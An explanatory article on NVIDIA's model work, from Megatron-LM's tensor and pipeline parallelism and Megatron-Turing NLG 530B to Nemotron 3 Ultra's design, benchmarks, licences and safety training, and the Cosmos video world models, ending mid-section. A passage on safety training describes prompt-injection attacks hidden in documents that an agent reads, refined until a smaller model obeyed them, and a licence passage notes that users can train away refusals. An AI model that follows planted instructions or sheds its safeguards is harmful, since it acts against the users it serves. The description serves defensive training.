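# NVIDIA's open-weight models, from Megatron-LM to Nemotron, and its case for open models

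## Megatron-LM and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most large AI models. Since 2019 it has also trained large models and written software for training them. Much of this work is free to download, including the Megatron-LM training code and, later, the Nemotron language models, but not Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, the 530-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA built with Microsoft in 2021.

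A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and, with enough hardware, run the model, alter it or train it further, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and sells or grants access. Open code lets outsiders repeat the training, but they have to find the data and pay for the computing themselves. Some researchers reserve "fully open" for releases that include data and code as well as weights. The comparison tables in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of models, list Apertus and OLMo as fully open, and Meta's Llama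 and Google's Gemma as only open-weight.

NVIDIA trains models partly because large models need a lot of its chips. *LLM Info*, a summary of the company's open-source work, lists growing developer communities around GPU workloads as one of the company's goals. Training is also a hard test of the hardware, and the Megatron papers are largely about the links between chips.

### Splitting one layer across several chips

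In 2019 the main obstacle to training larger models was memory. Training takes far more memory than the weights alone, because for every weight the chip also stores a gradient (how to adjust that weight) and running averages used by the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) used NVIDIA V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each and fitted a 1.2-billion-parameter model on one chip. The standard way to use many chips was data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and then pools its gradients with the others. This makes training faster, but the whole model still has to fit on each chip. Tools for splitting a model across chips already existed, including Google's GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, but they required developers to rewrite the model and relied on custom compilers.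 Megatron-LM needed only a few extra communication commands in PyTorch, a standard programming library.

Its method is tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside a layer. The models in question are transformers, stacks of near-identical layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block takes a matrix X, with one row per token, and computes

Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB,

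where A and B are matrices of weights and GeLU is a curved function that acts on each number separately. The curve is what makes the choice of split matter. If two chips divided A by rows, each would hold only part of every sum in XA, and GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. With parts of 3 and −2, the right answer is GeLU(1), about 0.84; applying GeLU to each part and adding gives about 2.95. The chips would have to stop and exchange results before they could go on. Megatron-LM avoids the stop as follows:

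1. Both chips receive all of X. Chip 1 holds the left-hand columns of A (call them A₁) and chip 2 the right-hand columns (A₂).
2. Chip 1 computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and chip 2 computes Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂). Every entry is already complete, so nobody has to wait.
3. The chips hold B by rows. Chip 1 has the rows that match Y₁ and computes Y₁B₁, while chip 2 computes Y₂B₂.
4. The chips add the two results, since Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. This addition across chips, an "all-reduce", is the block's only exchange in the forward pass.

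The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs one more all-reduce at the block's entrance. Attention is even easier to split because it already consists of separate "heads" that each compare tokens in their own way. Megatron-LM divides the query, key and value matrices by columns so that each head sits entirely on one chip, and divides the output matrix that follows by rows. The forward pass through attention again needs only one all-reduce, so a full layer needs two forward and two backward. Every chip runs its own copy of small operations such as layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between blocks, because repeating them is faster than sending the results between chips.

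### The 2019 experiment

Shoeybi and colleagues first measured speed. They ran models of 1.2, 2.5, 4.2 and 8.3 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight chips, and then ran 64 copies of each setup in parallel, using up to 512 chips. The baseline was the smallest model on a single chip, which ran at 39 trillion operations a second. Eight chips reached 77% of eight times that speed. For 512 chips, the abstract gives 76% and the body of the paper 74%; the reported total of 15.1 quadrillion operations a second fits the higher figure. According to the readme of NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* repository, efficiency on 512 chips was only 60% until the data-parallel copies exchanged gradients while still computing.

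The researchers then trained models based on OpenAI's GPT-2 at three sizes to see whether larger ones performed better. On WikiText103, a test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 19.31 at 355 million parameters to 12.76 at 2.5 billion and 10.81 at 8.3 billion, compared with a previous best of 15.79. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy for the same three sizes rose from 45.2% to 61.7% and then 66.5%, compared with a previous best of 63.2%.

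A second family of models followed the design of Google's BERT, which reads text in both directions. Earlier researchers had found that enlarging BERT made it worse, and Shoeybi and colleagues fixed this by moving the layer normalisation. Their 3.9-billion-parameter version scored 89.5% on RACE, a set of English exam questions. The 90.9% in the abstract comes from an ensemble of five models and is fairly compared with the 89.4% scored by a rival ALBERT ensemble. These records have long since been beaten. The paper's lasting contribution was to show that a modest change to ordinary code let the models keep growing.

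### Adding pipelines

Tensor parallelism is practical only up to a certain model size, because its constant all-reduces are fast between the eight chips inside one server but much slower between servers. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the limit at about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100 chips. To train larger models, they added pipeline parallelism, which splits the layers into successive stages on different chips. Only the values at the boundary between two stages have to be sent, so slow links between servers delay training less.

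The cost is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch of work reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. Splitting each batch into m microbatches keeps more stages busy at once. With p stages, the idle time, or "bubble", as a fraction of the ideal computing time is

(p − 1) / m.

With eight stages and 32 microbatches, the bubble is 7/32, or 22%. Narayanan and colleagues shrank it by giving each chip several separate slices of the model, for example layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Using v slices per chip shrinks the bubble by a factor of v but increases communication by the same factor. The net speedup was as much as 10%.

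The team's method was to use tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism across servers until the model fits, and data parallelism to spread the work over the remaining chips. A poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. With a good one, 3,072 A100s ran a trillion-parameter model at 52% of their theoretical peak, and the team estimated from this that a full training run would take 84 days. This was a speed test, and NVIDIA notes in its readme that the benchmark models were not trained to completion.

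### Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

The full-scale run came the same year. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how NVIDIA and Microsoft combined Megatron's tensor parallelism with the pipeline and data parallelism of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library. The model has 105 layers and 530 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. One copy spans 280 A100s in a sequence of 35 servers. Each server holds three layers and splits each layer across its eight chips.

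Training the model takes many GPUs because its parameters need so much memory. Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter: 6 for the weight (a 2-byte working copy and a 4-byte precise one), 6 for the gradient in the same two forms, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages.

- The total is 530 billion × 20 bytes = 10.6 terabytes.
- Tensor parallelism alone, over 8 chips, leaves 1,325 gigabytes per chip. An A100 holds 80.
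- Pipeline parallelism alone, over 35 chips, leaves about 303 gigabytes per chip.
- Both together, over 280 chips, leave about 38 gigabytes per chip.

The remaining 42 gigabytes or so are for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing these for a whole batch at once would take 16.9 terabytes across the model, even with a method that recomputes most of them. Processing the batch one sequence at a time cuts that to 8.8 gigabytes.

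The model was trained on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, which had 560 eight-chip servers. Speed per chip fell from 126 trillion operations a second on 280 servers to 113 trillion on 420, and the bubble, or pipeline idle time, explains a good part of the drop. The batch stayed at 1,920 sequences while the number of model copies rose from 8 to 12, so each pipeline processed 160 sequences per batch instead of 240, and its 35 stages were idle for a larger share of the time. The training data consisted of 270 billion tokens, mostly from English web pages and books, with much of the text from The Pile, a public collection by the research group EleutherAI. At the measured speeds, training on that many tokens would take between 35 and 48 days. An NVIDIA vice president said it took six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021).

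Tripling GPT-3's size improved scores, but unevenly. The scores below, in percent, are from Smith and colleagues. The two large models were given only a few worked examples in the prompt, while the specialist models had extra training on each task.

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 87.2 | – |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
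| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| RACE-h (harder exam questions) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 55.3 | 58.5 | 77.9 |

The gain on LAMBADA is under one point. On RACE-h, DeepMind's Gopher had already reached 71.6%, though with a different prompt format.

The paper is unusually blunt about bias. The team had trained the model without any countermeasures and then tested it. For 78% of 323 occupations, it gave male words a higher probability than female ones (GPT-3's figure was 83%, on a different list and template). When it completed sentences about people of different ethnicities, the words that stood out for Black people included "lazy" and "immoral", and the surrounding text was markedly more negative than for Asian or white people. On gender the picture was milder, with almost 80 of the 100 commonest adjectives the same for men and women.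 Smith and colleagues called the ethnicity results "clearly unacceptable for deployment" and wrote that nobody should put the model into production as it stood. The NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*|

 announcement of 2021 had been gentler, asking that any production use include "proper measures" against harm.

### What the public could get

The Megatron-LM code, including the training and evaluation scripts, was public from 2019, but NVIDIA did not release most of the trained models. In early 2024 the readme offered three sets of trained weights: two BERT models, one case-sensitive and one not, and a GPT model. Each had 345 million parameters, about 4% as many as the 8.3-billion-parameter model in the 2019 paper. NVIDIA's *Megatron GPT2 345M* page lists Wikipedia, RealNews, OpenWebText and CC-Stories as the sources of the GPT model's training text.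 NVIDIA hosted no training datasets but explained how to collect them.

The paper on the 530-billion-parameter model gives its architecture, settings and exact mix of 15 datasets. In November 2021 NVIDIA announced that it was making the model "available to enterprises", but VentureBeat reported that customers got recipes, scripts, code and an *untrained* model. An untrained model's weights are random numbers, so a buyer would have had to repeat the six weeks of training on a supercomputer. For this, NVIDIA recommended its own DGX SuperPOD systems, at $7 million to $60 million each. NVIDIA used the trained version internally. When a user asked for it on the company's developer forum, in a thread titled *MT-NLG* after the model's initials, staff only suggested other places to ask.

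NVIDIA announced outside access to the trained model in September 2022. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services* (2022) describes a cloud interface, with early access due the next month for developers who applied. Megatron-Turing was therefore a closed model built with open code. Black, Biderman and colleagues had already released both the weights and code for the model described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which had 20 billion parameters, less than a twenty-sixth as many as Megatron-Turing. To their knowledge, it was the largest model of its kind with public weights at the time.

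### Who uses the code

Other groups used the Megatron-LM code much more widely than the models. Microsoft used it in 2020 to train the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, and later maintained Megatron-DeepSpeed, a version combined with its own DeepSpeed library. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed to train the 176-billion-parameter open model described in *BLOOM* (2022). A team that later trained BLOOM further to improve its Chinese, in *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023), used BigScience's version to match the original architecture exactly.

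*MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, uses Megatron-LM as its baseline and reports training up to 1.34 times as fast. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published its version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in a modified copy of Megatron-LM that is cited in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). Muon works on whole matrices, and *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's success with it to luck, because older releases of Megatron-LM happened to divide the optimiser's data in a way that left most matrices intact.

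Megatron-LM can be used on other companies' chips, so NVIDIA's benefit from giving the software away cannot be exclusive use. Primus, a training framework from NVIDIA's rival AMD, can run on top of Megatron-LM, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained that way on AMD hardware.

NVIDIA still develops the code, now as a library called Megatron Core, with Megatron-LM as the worked example around it. Development has taken place openly on GitHub since December 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* page. The main change is that many of the large models people train are now mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. By NVIDIA's count, DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Splitting such small experts by tensor parallelism would leave each chip with very little work, so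 Megatron Core places whole experts on different chips and sends the tokens to them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. The paper's speed figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are NVIDIA's own benchmarks of those designs, and do not mean that DeepSeek or Alibaba trained with Megatron. NVIDIA did use it at scale to train its own Nemotron 3 family.

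## Nemotron: how the language models are built and what is released

Nemotron is NVIDIA's family of language models, and unlike Megatron-Turing, its weights are free to download. The first Nemotrons, with 8 billion parameters, came out in November 2023. Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, was a much larger dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token), meant largely for generating training data. Over the next year or so, NVIDIA slimmed down and retrained several of Meta's Llama models. NVIDIA's *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents* introduced one of the later ones, Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5. The company also kept training its own models from scratch, including Nemotron-H and Nemotron Nano 2 in 2025 and then the Nemotron 3 models. Nemotron 3 Nano, with about 30 billion parameters, came out in December 2025, Super (120 billion) in March 2026 and Ultra (550 billion)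 in June. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning succeeded Nano in August, and in October NVIDIA (2026) added Super VL, which also takes in images. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model that sorts requests and picks tools for other agents, is due in mid-December. On 1 December NVIDIA announced the next generation, starting with Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.

NVIDIA is building Nemotron 4 with the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that contribute data and expertise. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) lists Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the members, along with two new security firms, ReversingLabs and Veracode.

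### Mamba layers in place of attention

Ultra, the largest Nemotron so far, has 108 layers of three kinds: attention, Mamba and mixture of experts. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes the model in detail.

An attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The chip stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with the text. An agent that works for hours can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the chip has to read the whole cache to produce each new token.

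A Mamba layer keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, its state, and updates it at every token:

new state = a × old state + information from the new token,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets. The price is that a fixed state cannot hold everything, so exact recall of a detail from far back is harder. Ultra therefore keeps some attention layers.

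The dimensions in the report imply 48 Mamba layers, 48 mixture-of-experts layers and only 12 attention layers. At 8 bits per number, each attention layer stores 512 bytes per token, so the 12 need about 6.4 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, Ultra's limit. If the 48 Mamba layers were also attention layers, all 60 would need about 32 gigabytes. The 48 Mamba states take 0.4 gigabytes at any text length, even at 32 bits per number. One 32-bit Mamba state takes as much memory as an attention layer's cache for 16,000 tokens, so in shorter conversations a Mamba layer uses more memory than an attention layer.

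### 512 experts, 22 at a time

In the mixture-of-experts layers, many small feed-forward networks ("experts") replace the single large one of an ordinary transformer. Each layer handles a token as follows:

1. A small set of weights, the router, gives each of the layer's 512 experts a score for this token.
2. The layer compresses the token's 8,192 numbers to 2,048, which makes the experts smaller and cuts the traffic between chips. NVIDIA calls this design LatentMoE.
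3. The 22 experts with the highest scores process the compressed token.
4. The layer combines their outputs, expands the result back to 8,192 numbers and adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

The 512 experts in each of 48 layers together hold about 515 billion of the model's 550 billion parameters. Each token uses about 22 billion of these expert parameters and about 33 billion from the rest of the model, for a total of 55 billion active parameters.

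Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Ultra therefore needs about 110 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 1.1 trillion. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, so training Ultra on 20 trillion tokens required about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what the dense model would need.

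Memory is another matter. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all 550 billion weights have to be at hand:

- At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take 1.1 terabytes. That is fourteen 80-gigabyte chips for the weights alone, or two eight-chip servers in practice.
- At 4 bits each, they would take 275 gigabytes.
- NVIDIA's compressed version averages 5.03 bits, because some layers lose too much accuracy at 4. That comes to about 346 gigabytes, which fits in one eight-chip server with room for the caches.

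A company or a university department can run Ultra, but somebody with a gaming card cannot. The Nemotron model suited to a gaming card is Lightning, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4-bit precision.

### Drafting tokens and training in 4 bits

A language model normally needs one full pass per token. Multi-token prediction adds a small block that drafts the next several tokens. The main model checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the tokens it accepts. With seven-token drafts, Ultra advances 4.6 tokens per pass on average, ranging from 2.9 in role-play to 5.5 in coding. The speedup is smaller because drafting and checking also take time. When NVIDIA used the method to speed up text generation during reinforcement learning, the best setting was 1.46 times as fast as running without drafts.

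NVIDIA also did most of the first training pass, over bulk text, in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that its Blackwell chips multiply faster than 16-bit numbers. Four bits allow only 16 values, so small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that stretches those values to fit. The team kept the last 16 layers and other sensitive parts in higher precision. To measure the format's effect, it branched off at three points, switched everything to 16 bits and continued training for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss (its prediction error) was less than 0.4% higher on average. The gap nearly disappeared in the last branch, but by then both versions were going wrong in the same way, so that result is poor evidence that the format is harmless.

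The report says the loss began to climb around 8 trillion tokens. The team traced this to adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, a shortcut unrelated to the 4-bit format, which caused the small contributions from the drafting block to be lost to rounding. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and switching to 32 bits fixed the problem. The loss climbed again around 16 trillion tokens, and the team did not find the cause. One expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer had been getting about 12 times its fair share of tokens, but the team regards that as a symptom at most. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate early and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

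### Post-training with more than ten teachers

Post-training started with worked examples, a large share of them generated by other developers' open models. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 models produced the answers for 3.7 million maths examples, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced those for 3.5 million competitive programming examples. Training on another model's output is called distillation. The leading American open model of mid-2026 was therefore trained on a good deal of output from Chinese models.

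Reinforcement learning came next: the model attempted tasks in coding, search, office work and other fields, and mostly automatic checks rewarded success. With so many kinds of task in the mix, each got only a few examples per batch. NVIDIA's answer was to train more than ten specialised copies of the model and merge their skills back into one, a step it calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that field grades every token:

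reward = log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student).

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the reward is log 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −1.39. Each token gets its own reward, which identifies which steps to change, whereas an ordinary reward arrives only once, at the end of the task.

Distillation worked well for agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where a model completes jobs at a command line, the student's score rose from 44.5% to 54.0%, above the teacher's 50.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose only from 25.6% to 26.7%, while the teacher scored 32.1%. NVIDIA says this is because teachers only grade what the student generates, so they can't pass on reasoning that the student never produces. That seems right, because this teacher had been trained on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro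 that the student had not.

### NVIDIA's own figures

Ultra's results against six other open models are mixed, although the report describes its accuracy as "on-par" with such models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ultra comes third with 56.4%, well behind Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI, which scores 67.2%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, its 70.7% is the lowest of the seven. It does better on PinchBench, another agent test, where its 90.0% is within 1.3 points of the best score. The PinchBench result deserves more weight than most because NVIDIA did not use the test during development and ran it only once, on the finished model.

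NVIDIA's main claim for Ultra is speed. When each model read 8,000 tokens and wrote 64,000, NVIDIA measured Ultra's throughput at 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 both have fewer active parameters than Ultra, so its advantage over them probably comes from its small KV cache, which helps with outputs this long. But NVIDIA ran Ultra on its own serving software and the other models on vLLM, a general-purpose alternative, so the software may account for some of the difference. Throughput also measures the total output of a fully loaded machine, not the speed one user sees.

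For Nemotron 4 Super, NVIDIA promises tokens "5x faster". Outsiders can't check this until the model is out.

### Outside tests

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. At Ultra's release in June, the firm's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it a score of 47.7, the highest of any American open-weight model and ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2. The firm ran these tests before release in partnership with NVIDIA. The best closed model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

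In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index with harder tests, 60% of which, by weight, have private questions or answers. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, but the rankings are still informative.

| | June 2026 (old index) | October–December 2026 (new index) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 12 |
| Top Chinese open model | 54 (Kimi K2.6) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
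| Top closed model | 61 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

In the right-hand column, the rivals' scores are from the new index's launch on 27 October, and Ultra's is from December, after minor revisions to some tests. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at the launch but had promised them by 4 November. The best models with weights already out were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. Ultra is far behind whether or not Kimi is counted, and its score of 12 is half the median for large open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*.

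Some of these rivals are months newer, which explains part of the fall. The agent tasks in the new tests are also much harder. Ultra scored 0.5% on the current Terminal-Bench and 1.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code by whether a project's maintainer would accept it. Public benchmarks may also have overstated the model's ability. NVIDIA generated some of its training data from the training questions of public benchmarks, and in a smaller trial this raised the score on GPQA, a science test, from 30.8% to 41.9%. The team kept the test questions out of this data, so this wasn't cheating, but practice on one format helps less when the questions are private and the format is new.

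The smaller and newer Lightning shows a milder version of the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 24 on its index in August, level with gpt-oss-120b, a model about four times its size. On a later version of the index it scores 6, just under the median of 8 for open models of similar size (Artificial Analysis, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*).

Outside figures are consistent with NVIDIA's claims about speed, though they measure something different. Artificial Analysis found that Ultra produced 181 tokens a second and took 4.7 minutes per task, against a median of 14.2 for large open models. Ultra took less time partly because it wrote less, using 61 million tokens over the whole index where the median model used 106 million. Despite this efficiency, it costs slightly more than the median to rent, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.30 per million output tokens.

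### What is public, and on what terms

NVIDIA released far more with Ultra than most open-weight developers do with their models. It published the weights from before and after post-training, a compressed version, and the model used to judge Ultra's chat answers during reinforcement learning. It also released training recipes, reinforcement-learning environments and several datasets, including 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub.

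The release is still incomplete. For the Nemotron 3 family, NVIDIA promised only the data it has the right to redistribute. The Ultra report mentions an "internal proprietary dataset" of science problems and an internal environment for testing GPU code. The specialised teachers are not on the report's list of released models either, so anyone who wants to repeat the merging step has to train them again. Few could afford to do so, since NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning jobs ran on more than 3,000 GPUs.

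The licence has become looser over time. The NVIDIA Open Model License, which covered earlier Nemotron models, allows commercial use and modified versions. But it automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass or weaken a safety guardrail without a substantially similar replacement suited to their use. The clause matters because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the developer cannot technically prevent it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Nemotron 3 Super was released under a separate NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License.

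*Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that NVIDIA switched to OpenMDW 1.1 for Ultra. This Linux Foundation licence treats weights, code and data as one package, and people may do almost anything with the package as long as they pass on the licence and the notices of origin. It has no guardrail clause, so users can strip out Ultra's refusals without breaking the licence, though what they do next may be illegal. NVIDIA has since used OpenMDW 1.1 for Lightning and, according to Unsloth's copy, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, for Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter member of the 3.5 family.

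### Safety training

Those refusals come from about 135,000 training examples, a third of them in English and the rest machine-translated into six other languages. Each pairs a prompt with a written policy, and the model learns to reason about the policy before it answers. To catch bad translations, the team translated each translated example back into English and dropped those that differed too much from the original, about 10–15% per language.

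One of the specialised teachers dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a CV or a support ticket. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each hidden instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. The model then had to finish the user's task without making the tool call the attacker wanted. This design is sensible and has a clear pass mark, but it is lenient. The check counts an attack as resisted if the agent calls the targeted tool with different details, and an attack that works on a 30-billion-parameter model may not be much of a test for one with 550 billion.

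It is harder to tell how well any of this worked, because the report's main results table has dozens of scores for agent work, reasoning, chat and languages but none for harmful requests or prompt injection. The table does cover made-up answers. NVIDIA trained Ultra to decline when unsure, and tested it on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. When Ultra did not know the right answer, it avoided giving a false one 4.8% of the time after the first stage of post-training and 78.7% of the time at the end. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same final rate, 77.4%, and also found that Ultra answered only 21% of the questions correctly.

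### The authors' lawsuit

NVIDIA has also been sued over its training data. In March 2024 three novelists, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, filed a lawsuit in a federal court in California. They alleged that the company had trained its NeMo Megatron models, forerunners of Nemotron, on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Books3 was part of The Pile, the public collection that also supplied much of the text for Megatron-Turing. The novelists could make the connection because NVIDIA had named The Pile as a source. In an expanded complaint, which became public in January 2026, the plaintiffs also allege that NVIDIA staff approached Anna's Archive, a pirate library, for access to millions more books. NVIDIA denies infringement and argues that training on books is fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. As of early 2026 the case had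 not reached trial.

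## Cosmos: models that predict how physical scenes develop

Nemotron models write text. Cosmos, which NVIDIA launched in January 2025, is a family of world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop, usually as video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the task as

next frame = W(frames so far, c),

where W is the model and c is whatever acts on the scene, such as a robot's movement or a text instruction. Given a picture of a gripper around a cup and the command to lift, the model should produce video of the cup rising.

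Robot developers want world models because practice in the real world is slow and a half-trained robot breaks things. A world model could generate training video of situations that are rare or dangerous to film. It could also help test a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions. The model would predict what the cameras would see after each action, so developers could discard bad policies before trying them on a real robot. A robot could also use the model to predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best one, though its choices would be only as good as the predictions. The 2025 paper lists these uses but tests none of them, and its evidence concerns the quality of the video.

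### From 20 million hours to 100 million clips

NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of video from proprietary datasets and the internet, including driving, hands handling objects and scenes from nature. The paper describes how it prepared them:

1. **Cutting.** A neural network finds the points where one shot changes to another. The software drops shots shorter than 2 seconds and splits those longer than 60.
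2. **Filtering.** Classifiers remove static or shaky clips, the 15% with the worst visual distortion, and clips with a lot of text added in editing. They also remove animation and video-game footage, where objects may not move realistically.
3. **Captioning.** A 13-billion-parameter model looks at eight frames from each clip and writes a description, 97 words long on average.
4. **Removing duplicates.** The software groups similar clips and keeps the copy with the highest resolution. This step removes about 30% of the data.

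About 100 million clips remained for the main training, plus 10 million for fine-tuning. No clip is longer than a minute, so the 100 million add up to at most 1.7 million hours, or about 8% of the raw video. NVIDIA trained all the models in the paper on 10,000 of its H100 chips over three months.

### Compressing the video

A clip of 121 frames at 1280 × 704 pixels contains about 327 million colour values, far too many for a transformer. A separate network, the tokenizer, compresses the clip eightfold in each of height, width and time. It encodes the first frame alone and then each group of eight frames together, which gives 1 + 120/8 = 16 time slices. Each slice has 160 × 88 positions with 16 numbers at each position, so the clip shrinks to 3.6 million numbers, about a ninetieth of the original. The model then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring positions into one token, which gives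 80 × 44 tokens per slice and 56,320 in total.

The tokenizer processes each frame using only that frame and earlier ones. This suits robots, which don't have access to future frames. It also lets the tokenizer treat a still image as a one-frame video, so NVIDIA could train on images too.

The paper's diffusion models use that tokenizer. Its other family of models, the autoregressive models, needs tokens that are whole numbers, like those of a language model. The tokenizer for these models has a vocabulary of 64,000 and compresses height and width sixteenfold each, so 33 frames at 1024 × 640 become 12,800 tokens. The heavier compression loses detail, and on a standard video test, this tokenizer's reconstructions had roughly four times the squared error of the first tokenizer's.

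### Two ways to generate the next frames

The diffusion models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, learn to remove noise. In training, the software takes a clean clip x, adds random noise n of strength σ, and asks the model D for the original. The error to minimise is

‖D(x + n; σ) − x‖².

The model generates video by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps, producing all the frames together. To continue an existing video, the software puts the known frames at the front and the model fills in the rest. Repeating this produces longer videos, with the last nine frames of each piece used as the start of the next.

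The autoregressive models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, work like language models but predict video tokens instead of text. Versions with 5 and 13 billion parameters also take text instructions. The 12-billion-parameter model's weights, gradients and optimiser data took up 192 gigabytes of memory, so NVIDIA split each layer across several chips using the tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM.

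Diffusion models produce sharper video than autoregressive models, whose output was blurry enough that NVIDIA trained a diffusion model to clean it up. But techniques from language models can speed up autoregressive models, including drafting several tokens at once, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does. At a low resolution of 512 × 320, the 4-billion-parameter autoregressive model generated 10 frames a second on eight H100s, fast enough for real-time use. At full resolution, the 13-billion-parameter model took 109 seconds to produce 32 frames on one chip.

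### Adapting a model to a robot or a car

The general models are trained on a wide range of video, and a developer then trains one further on video from a particular machine. The paper gives several examples.

To adapt Cosmos to a humanoid robot made by 1X, NVIDIA trained it further on about 200 hours of video, cut into 12,000 short episodes, each with a one-sentence instruction. Ten people compared the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions with those of VideoLDM, an older video model given the same extra training. They preferred Cosmos 78.3% of the time and VideoLDM 13.0%. The test had only 23 episodes, so Cosmos probably won 18 and VideoLDM 3.

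For a robot arm, the added input was a list of seven numbers for each frame: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model predicts the next frame, then uses the next seven numbers to predict the one after that. On a measure of distance from real video (lower is better), the 7-billion-parameter model scored 190 and a rival, IRASim, scored 593.

The driving version needed much more data, 3.6 million 20-second clips from six cameras, or about 20,000 hours. It generates all six views at once and can follow a set path. Its videos strayed from the path by about 20 centimetres, but the same measurement on real video gave 13 centimetres, so much of that error probably comes from the measuring method.

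### Tests of geometry and physics

NVIDIA tested the general models in two ways. The first test checked whether a video shows a consistent three-dimensional space. If it does, standard software can usually work out the camera's path from the frames. The team used 500 clips of static scenes, mostly showing a camera moving through a room.

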